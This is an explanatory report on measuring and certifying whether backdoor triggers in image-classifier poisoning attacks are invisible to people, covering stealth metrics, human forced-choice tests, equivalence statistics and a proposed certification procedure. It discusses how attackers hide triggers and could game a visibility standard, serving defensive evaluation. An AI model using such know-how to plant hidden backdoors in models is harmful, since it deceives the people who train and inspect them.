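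TrojAI, a US government programme that NIST helped to create, develops ways to detect and investigate backdoors, also called Trojans. BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences. Neither project's aim requires a test of whether a trigger is visible, though either could include one.

The benchmark by Tajalli and colleagues does cover the image, with ten different measures. A program computes all of them.

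### Why researchers haven't agreed

Papers make different claims in similar words. Liu and colleagues quote the inventors of one attack, who describe its trigger as "human imperceptible", and the inventors of another, who describe its poisoned images as "natural with correct labels". Comparing the image with its original would test the first claim but not the second. This makes agreement harder, but it can't be the whole explanation, because standards exist partly to define terms, as the 2015 image-coding standard did for "visually lossless".

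Researchers can also publish an attack without proving that it is invisible. According to Tajalli and colleagues, researchers commonly judge attacks by their success rate and the model's accuracy on clean images. A program can calculate both without anyone deciding who the observer is. In 2022, Liu and colleagues knew of very few attack papers that included tests of their stealth claims. They cited two with human evaluators and three with similarity scores. Such tests have since become more common, but an attack's inventors still choose which to run.

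*Flashy Backdoor* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2024) shows how that choice can mislead. It attacks models that use event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of ordinary pictures. The trigger is a flash that fills the whole frame. In a digital test on 116 recordings, it scored 40.06 dB on PSNR and 0.95 on SSIM, and the paper calls the triggers "highly stealthy". But anyone in the room would presumably notice the light used in the physical version.

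The scores cover the whole recording, although the flash fills only the first frame. The paper also treats a PSNR above 40 dB as very good, but PSNR depends on the largest possible pixel value, and the pixel values here are counts of brightness changes, which have no upper limit. With the paper's average MSE of 0.44, PSNR would be about 24 dB for a maximum of 10 and about 52 dB for the usual 255.

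Riaño and colleagues conclude from the same figures that the triggers are stealthy and that the scores are ineffective at picking out poisoned recordings. If the scores are ineffective, they are poor evidence of stealth. Measuring entropy, one of the paper's alternatives, worked better. A frame filled by the flash is easy to spot because it has very low entropy, meaning that its values hardly vary. The researchers consider it impractical for a user to check every frame this way, but a program could do it automatically.

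Cost explains why many papers leave out human tests, but not why the field has no standard. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of testing one attack with 50 people at about £215. Tajalli and colleagues study 13 triggers, counting training and test versions separately, on four data sets. Testing all 52 combinations at that price would cost about £11,000, which several research groups could share. Getting reliable answers may be harder than paying for the tests. Liu and colleagues got almost random answers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, even from workers with approval ratings above 95%.

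A single pass mark would not suit every inspector, because some have the original image and others do not. A colour filter that almost everyone notices beside the original can go unnoticed by someone who has only the filtered image. But a standard can contain several tests. The image-coding standards already set different viewing distances for different screens, and a standard for triggers could set different tests for inspectors with and without the original.

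Lack of demand may matter more than any of these obstacles. Display manufacturers need to know that compressed pictures look right before they sell a product, but no customer depends on a trigger being invisible. Defenders may not have felt much urgency either. NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, and none of the cases it documents involved an image trigger. They involved a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service.

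### People, scores or several measurements

Liu and colleagues call user-based evaluation the "golden standard" for claims of stealth. Attackers try to hide triggers because even a novice who can't examine a model's code or parameters can look at its images, so people should test whether the triggers are noticeable. The researchers accept a score in place of a user study only for noise spread over the whole image, and only if the limit is strict enough.

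Testing with human observers is the right approach for any claim about what people can see, but it isn't yet a standard. Two such tests of WaNet, run under very different conditions, produced a d′ of 1.23 in its inventors' test and 0.23 among students who had seen clean examples.

Riaño and colleagues prefer scores because they consider manual inspection slow, error-prone, subjective and impractical for large data sets. They are right about screening whole data sets. At the pace of the students with clean examples, 66 seconds for 20 images, one person would need about 46 hours to inspect the CIFAR-10 training set and more than 1,200 hours for the 1.35 million images in ImageNet. But testing whether a trigger is visible takes only a sample of perhaps a few hundred images. The subjectivity is also manageable, since a forced-choice test or a calculation of d′ separates people's ability to see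 a trigger from their readiness to report one.

Tajalli and colleagues advise against relying on any single score, because attackers can optimise against a fixed benchmark. Their own results support this, since the attacks that left the smallest traces in the image, the features or the parameters were each designed to hide the backdoor in that same place. A good score on one measure may therefore show only that the attack was designed to do well on it.

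### A template for reporting

Instead of a pass mark, Tajalli and colleagues suggest what every evaluation of an attack should report:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Attack | What the attacker can control, the poisoning rate, accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate |
| Image | Both pixel-level and perceptual scores, where possible |
| Features | How far poisoned images separate from clean ones overall, plus a class-by-class measure if they may split into groups |
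| Parameters | How strongly parts of the model respond to the trigger and how much those parts affect its output, if the evaluator has access to the model |

A paper should also specify where it claims the backdoor is hidden. If it claims stealth in general, it should include at least one measure each for the image, the features and the parameters. For image scores, the researchers want papers to give the trigger settings and image resolution, and to state whether the scores describe the training images or those that later activate the backdoor.

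The class-by-class measure in the template deals with a weakness of the silhouette score, which treats all poisoned images as one group. WaNet's poisoned images can form separate clumps according to their original class. The new measure, CDBI, compares each clump with the clean images of the target class:

CDBI = average over original classes of (S₁ + S₂) / M

Here S₁ and S₂ are the average distances of the clean and poisoned images from the centres of their own groups, and M is the distance between the two centres. A higher value means more overlap, so the poisoned images are better hidden. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, WaNet is better hidden than the blended picture according to the silhouette score (0.382 against 0.473, where lower is better) but worse hidden according to CDBI (0.641 against 0.738). Tajalli and colleagues advise researchers to expect such disagreements and use them to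 work out where an attack leaves traces.

The attack success rate belongs in the same report because it can depend heavily on the model. On CIFAR-10, BppAttack succeeded 99.8% of the time with ResNet18, 59.5% with VGG16, and only 3.5% with a small vision transformer, a newer type of network. The trigger would be equally hard to see in all three cases, but in the last it would be almost useless to an attacker.

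The template would make papers much easier to compare, but it requires no human test and sets no pass mark, so completing it can't establish whether a trigger is invisible. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that image scores are imperfect substitutes for human perception. The parameter measures rely on the channels of convolutional networks such as ResNet18, so they are also hard to apply to transformers.

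### Would a standard help attackers?

If an official standard published a limit, attackers could train triggers to meet it, as they already do with a chosen PSNR. NIST notes that research tends towards attacks that are harder to detect.

How much a standard would help attackers depends on the kind of test. An attacker can compute a score immediately, and it usually shows which way to adjust each pixel. A panel of people is slower and gives no such guidance, so the attacker would have to pay for new judgments after every change or train a program to predict them. A trigger that passed a good human test would also be hard for people to see, which isn't necessarily true of one that reaches a PSNR target. Keeping the test secret would offer little protection, because attackers can run their own, and the human test of WaNet used only 40 people and 50 images for each attack.

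Defenders have to make decisions based on claims they can't compare. "Imperceptible" might mean that trained observers did no better than chance, or only that a program returned 28 dB. A defender who wrongly assumed that a trigger had been tested on observers might stop looking for triggers that people could have caught.

The risk that attackers will game a standard is a reason to test it before relying on it. NIST recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, because many defences seem strong until an unforeseen attack defeats them. Researchers could test a visibility standard the same way, by trying to build obvious triggers that pass. Any that passed would show the standards body what to fix. Standards are routinely revised; ISO/IEC, for example, amended its 2015 image-coding tests in 2020.

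## What a certificate of invisibility would have to state and prove

No test can show that people do exactly no better than guessing, because a finite number of answers always leaves room for a small advantage. A tester can show that any advantage is smaller than a stated limit. The strongest claim that a test with people can support therefore has this form:

A certificate of invisibility would have to state, with confidence 1 − α, that the share of correct forced choices is below ½ + δ for a specified group of observers, level of access to the originals, set of viewing conditions, image population and trigger strength.

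Here δ is the largest advantage over guessing that the certificate allows. If δ is 5 percentage points, observers must get fewer than 55% of two-alternative forced choices right. The risk of wrongly certifying a trigger is α, so if α is 0.05, a trigger that observers pick out correctly in 55% or more of those choices has at most a 5% chance of passing.

A real certificate might cover adults with normal eyesight who have seen examples of the trigger. They compare each image with its original for up to 10 seconds, at 45 centimetres from a specified monitor. The images are a random sample of ImageNet photographs, and the trigger is at a strength that activates the backdoor at least 90% of the time. Leaving out any part of the claim makes it unreliable:

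| Part left out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Observers | WaNet's predicted forced-choice score was 81% for people who had learned to look for warping, but 56% for students who hadn't |
| Access to originals | Students noticed the Nashville filter 98.6% of the time beside the original, and at most 39% of the time without it |
| Viewing conditions | Magnifying, amplifying and flickering roughly doubled the differences that people saw in compressed pictures |
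| Population of images | Noise that is hard to see in a detailed photograph can be obvious on a plain background |
| Trigger strength | Narcissus changes pixels by up to 6% of the brightness range in training and 19% in use |
| δ | Almost any score can count as "close to chance" |
| α | A lucky result from a few answers counts as much as a result from thousands |

Image-coding engineers already accept such conditions. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2015) notes that the choice of images and the observers' ages affect its test results.

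### Why "no different from guessing" is not proof

Suppose 20 people each judge one pair of images and 14 choose correctly. People who guess would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This doesn't show that people can't see the trigger, because even if their true accuracy were 65%, a test this small would give a non-significant result about three times in four. Researchers who treat a non-significant result as evidence of invisibility can make that finding more likely by testing fewer people.

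The mistake is common in other fields. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. In almost all of them, the only basis for the conclusion was a non-significant result.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester starts by assuming that accuracy is at least ½ + δ, and certifies the trigger only if the data make that assumption implausible. In practice, this means calculating an upper bound on accuracy and checking that it is below the limit. If p is the observed share of correct answers and n is the number of independent answers, the one-sided 95% upper bound is approximately

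p + 1.645 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

| Correct answers | Upper bound | Significantly better than guessing? | Shown to be below 55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 58.2% | no | no |
| 500 of 1,000 | 52.6% | no | yes |
| 5,150 of 10,000 | 52.3% | yes | yes |
| 600 of 1,000 | 62.5% | yes | no |

The first two results both match guessing exactly, but only the second is good enough for a certificate. In the third row, people can detect the trigger slightly better than by guessing, but it passes because their advantage is smaller than the limit.

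Other fields already use tests of this kind. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021) describes the triangle test, in which people receive three samples, two of them alike, and pick the odd one out. Food companies can use it to check whether a changed recipe tastes the same, and the latest edition extends it beyond food and drink. When the results are analysed for similarity instead of difference, they can show that any difference is too small to matter, but ISO warns that "it is not possible to prove that two products are identical".

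*TextSeal* (2026), which describes a hidden watermark for AI-generated text, shows how a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can disagree. People compared watermarked and ordinary text in five languages and showed no significant preference in any of them. In an equivalence test with a limit of 5 percentage points, four languages passed but Arabic narrowly failed (p = 0.06) because its results were less precise. *TextSeal* measured preference rather than detection, but the statistical problem is the same.

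The watermark test also has a lower limit, and a test for triggers may need one too. Observers who choose the wrong image 60% of the time can evidently tell the two images apart. This could happen if a trigger smoothed away some noise and made the poisoned image look cleaner than the original.

### How many answers it takes

The number of independent answers needed is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · 0.25 / δ²

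where z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance that a truly invisible trigger passes. With δ at 5 percentage points, n is about 620, and the trigger passes if no more than 320 of the answers are correct. Testing for a lower limit as well raises the number to about 860.

Stricter limits need many more answers, since halving δ quadruples n. A limit of 52% takes about 3,900 answers and a limit of 51% about 15,500. A slightly visible trigger also needs a larger test. If people's true accuracy is 52%, a test needs about 1,700 answers to have an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is below 55%.

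A security certificate should base its limit, δ, on what an inspector could do with the advantage, and δ should be fixed before anyone sees the data. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a limit use the smallest effect they have the resources to test for. That would be a poor rule for a security certificate, because a tester with less money could set a more lenient limit. ISO recommends using the same limit for all tests whose results people will compare.

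Three triggers came close to chance in their inventors' own tests. Their estimated accuracies are almost the same, but the upper bounds are not:

| Trigger | Answers | Estimated forced-choice accuracy | Upper bound if all answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 2,000 | 51% | 53% |
| INACTIVE | 500 | 51% | 56% |
| InvLBA, pictures of cars | 4,000 | 51% | 52% |

INACTIVE would fail a 55% limit because five people gave too few answers. Xiang and colleagues based their claim for InvLBA on the lack of a significant difference from guessing, although their data could have supported the better argument. But the upper bounds for InvLBA and BppAttack depend on treating thousands of answers from 20 or 40 people as independent.

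Reversing the burden of proof also creates a new problem, because careless answers then help a trigger pass. If attentive observers are right 60% of the time but half of the panel clicks at random, the measured accuracy is 55%. With answers as random as those Liu and colleagues got on Amazon Mechanical Turk, even a bright yellow square could be certified as invisible.

### Repeated answers and small sets of pictures

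ISO recommends about 60 people for a similarity test, twice as many as for a difference test, and prefers that each person judge only one set of samples. It warns that three answers from each of ten people don't count as 30 independent answers when testing for similarity, although they do when testing for difference.

This makes sense because the two tests start from different assumptions. A difference test assumes that nobody can tell the samples apart, so every answer is a guess and it doesn't matter who gives it. A similarity test assumes that some people can see the difference. Someone who sees it once will probably see it again, so a second answer from that person adds less information than an answer from someone new.

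Repeated answers about one image have the same weakness. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* points out that the items in an experiment are only a random sample of the items researchers want to draw conclusions about. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about brain scanning, where researchers often rely on as few as five pictures, though they would never rely on five very different people. The tests of WaNet and BppAttack each used 25 traffic signs. If a trigger were obvious on 5% of signs, a random sample of 25 would include none of those signs 28% of the time, however many people looked at the sample.

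Suppose every one of P people judges every one of I images, giving n answers in total. The uncertainty in the average accuracy is then roughly

standard error² = σₚ²/P + σᵢ²/I + σᵣ²/n

where σₚ is how much true accuracy varies between people, σᵢ is how much it varies between images, and σᵣ is the remaining randomness in individual answers. Collecting more answers from the same people about the same images shrinks only the last term. The table assumes that σₚ is 5 percentage points and σᵢ is 10. The margin is the distance from the observed accuracy to the 95% upper bound.

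| People | Images | Answers | Margin if all answers were independent | Margin allowing for people and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 3.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 20 | 25 | 5,000 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 40 | 125 | 5,000 | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |

With the same total of 5,000 answers, using more people and more images helps much more than asking everyone to judge each image ten times. The usual way to estimate these variations from real data is a mixed-effects model, which treats both people and images as random samples. Fazlija and colleagues used one in their study of recoloured and redrawn images.

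*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people judging 40 items. With the variation assumed in the table, 40 people and 40 images would give a margin of 3.5 points, so a trigger could pass a 55% limit only if the observed accuracy was 51.5% or less.

### The sharpest observer and the plainest background

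Average accuracy can be below 55% even if some people always see the trigger. If 10% of observers always choose correctly and the rest guess, the average is exactly 55%. The average would be the same if the trigger were obvious to everyone on one image in ten and invisible on the rest. In that case, an auditor who looked at 40 poisoned images would almost certainly find one with an obvious trigger.

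A certificate therefore also needs a limit on the share of images in which the trigger is easy to detect. If a tester draws 59 images at random and none exceeds a chosen level of detection, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the images in the population exceed it, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A limit of 1% requires 299 images.

The level for a single image has to be looser than 55%, or each image would need hundreds of answers. The tester could use 75% (one just noticeable difference, or JND) and ask 80 people to judge each of 62 images. The three extra images allow for mistakes about individual images. An image passes if no more than 52 of its 80 answers are right, and the trigger passes if all 62 images do. A trigger that nobody can see would pass about 85% of the time. Under the assumptions in the table above, the same 4,960 answers would give a margin of about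 2.5 points on the average accuracy.

Finding the sharpest observer is harder, because the top score may be due to luck. If 20 people guess on 50 pairs each, the best will typically get about 32 right. The tester should invite the top scorers back and test them on new images. Those who score well again can probably see the trigger. If the certificate covers expert inspectors, the panel must also include experts, because familiarity may improve performance, as ISO notes.

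A random sample may contain few of the images on which a trigger is most visible. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026) recommends that tests of compression include "challenge images", which represent the worst cases. These might be clear skies and white walls for a noise trigger, or circles and straight lines for a warp. The tester should report these results separately, because adding difficult images to the random sample would make the average depend on how many were added. A trigger that passes on the hardest images the tester could find may still fail on harder ones.

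### Why a certificate for one image does not cover a data set

Students who had seen clean examples detected WaNet with a d′ of only 0.23. But an inspector can combine weak evidence from many images, as software can. For a batch of 50 independent images that are either all clean or all poisoned, adding up an equally sensitive inspector's scores gives a sensitivity of

0.23 · √50 ≈ 1.63

An inspector who has to call a single image or batch clean or poisoned, and who favours neither answer, is right with probability Φ(d′/2). That is about 55% for one image and 79% for the batch. (Forced-choice scores are higher for the same d′ because the observer can compare a poisoned image with a clean one.)

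To keep the inspector's accuracy on the batch below 55%, d′ for a single image would have to be below 0.036. That corresponds to a forced-choice accuracy of 51%, which takes about 15,500 independent answers to establish. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to the batch size, so a batch of 500 images would take about 150,000. At that precision, a small flaw in the test, such as a difference in how the clean and poisoned files load, could affect the result more than the trigger does.

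Usually only a small share of the images in a real training set carries the trigger. If that share is s, the sensitivity for the whole set is about s · √n · d′. For 50,000 images with 1% poisoned, the sensitivity is 0.51, and the inspector would be right 60% of the time. With 5% poisoned, it is 2.6, and the inspector would be right 90% of the time.

These figures apply to an inspector who knows what total score to expect from clean images, never gets tired and adds up the scores perfectly. Real people would do worse. A tester could measure how much worse by showing observers two folders of images and asking which one is poisoned. That test would also pick up clues that emerge only from comparing images, such as the same faint smudge in the corner of every picture.

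### A full test, step by step

The following procedure combines methods from image coding, food testing, psychology and studies of altered images. No standards body has adopted it, and its numbers are only examples.

1. Write down the claim. The tester fixes every part of it in advance, along with the number of observers and images, the rules for excluding answers and the method of analysis. The trigger's inventor hands over a program that adds the trigger, with its settings fixed.

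2. Confirm that the backdoor works. The tester measures the attack success rate with the same program and settings, because a trigger of zero strength would pass any visual test. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, AdvPP was the attack that people found hardest to spot, but it worked on only 8% of images. The most obvious attack, NCF, worked on 92%. If the attacker uses a faint trigger in training and a stronger one later, both need testing.

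3. Draw the images at random from the stated population, after the inventor has handed over the program. The tester saves clean and poisoned images in the same format, size and quality, so that they differ only in the trigger. The challenge images form a separate set.

4. Recruit and train the observers. ISO/IEC excludes anyone who helped choose the images and recommends at least six practice examples, on different pictures, with feedback. The tester should check eyesight and colour vision directly. In the first experiment by Fazlija and colleagues, 17 of the 128 people invited failed a colour-vision test, although all had reported normal colour vision. Some of them were probably just inattentive. Only 74 people gave usable results.

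5. Add trap questions. Because carelessness helps a trigger pass, the tester should also include some faint changes that earlier panels could see. If attentive observers miss those as well, the test isn't sensitive enough to certify anything.

6. Run a forced choice with originals. The side-by-side test from the 2015 image-coding standard is suitable, with the poisoned image in place of the compressed one.

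7. Run a forced choice without originals, using different observers. Each pair consists of a poisoned image and a clean image of a different scene. No observer should see both versions of the same picture, since the clean one would serve as the original.

8. Analyse the answers with a model that includes both people and images. The tester calculates the upper bound on average accuracy and the share of images above the second limit, separately for each condition. The trigger has to pass in every condition that the certificate covers. The tester shouldn't stop early because the results look good, since that raises the risk of a false pass.

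9. Report everything another laboratory would need to repeat the test, including the program, the images, the screens and the raw answers. The report should also give the number of people excluded and the results for each image. Fazlija and colleagues recommend including participants' demographics, pay and time spent as well.

10. State when the certificate expires. It should lapse if anyone changes the trigger's strength, the image size or the file format, or if inspectors start using tools that the observers didn't have. It should also lapse when examples of the trigger become widely known, unless the observers had already learned to recognise it.

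### Cost, gaming and new viewing tools

Cost is a weak objection to testing single images. At the rate Fazlija and colleagues estimated, 80 people would cost about £340. Even if comparing pairs took twice as long, testing an image both with and without its original would probably cost less than £1,500, excluding the tester's time and a controlled laboratory. The objection is stronger for large batches, where the number of answers needed soon becomes impractical.

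Gaming is a more serious problem because an inventor can keep trying. Suppose a trigger is just visible enough that it should fail, and has a 5% chance of passing each test. An inventor who submits 20 such triggers has a 64% chance of getting at least one certificate. Testers could counter this by registering every attempt before it starts and demanding stronger evidence after each failure. They could also fix the program before selecting the images, so that an inventor can't choose only pictures that hide the trigger. An inventor who pays for the test also benefits if the observers are careless, so someone else should recruit them.

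New viewing tools can make a correct certificate out of date. A score of 55% correct corresponds to a change of about 0.19 JND. In the trial by Testolina and colleagues, zoom, amplification and flicker together roughly doubled the perceived change in compressed images. If they did the same for a trigger, the change would be about 0.37 JND and observers would be right about 60% of the time. The original finding would still be true for people without those tools, but an inspector who had them could no longer rely on it.

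The certificate also wouldn't cover detection by software that analyses the image or the model. The tester could make a certificate last longer by letting observers magnify the images and adjust the contrast from the start, though fewer triggers would then pass.
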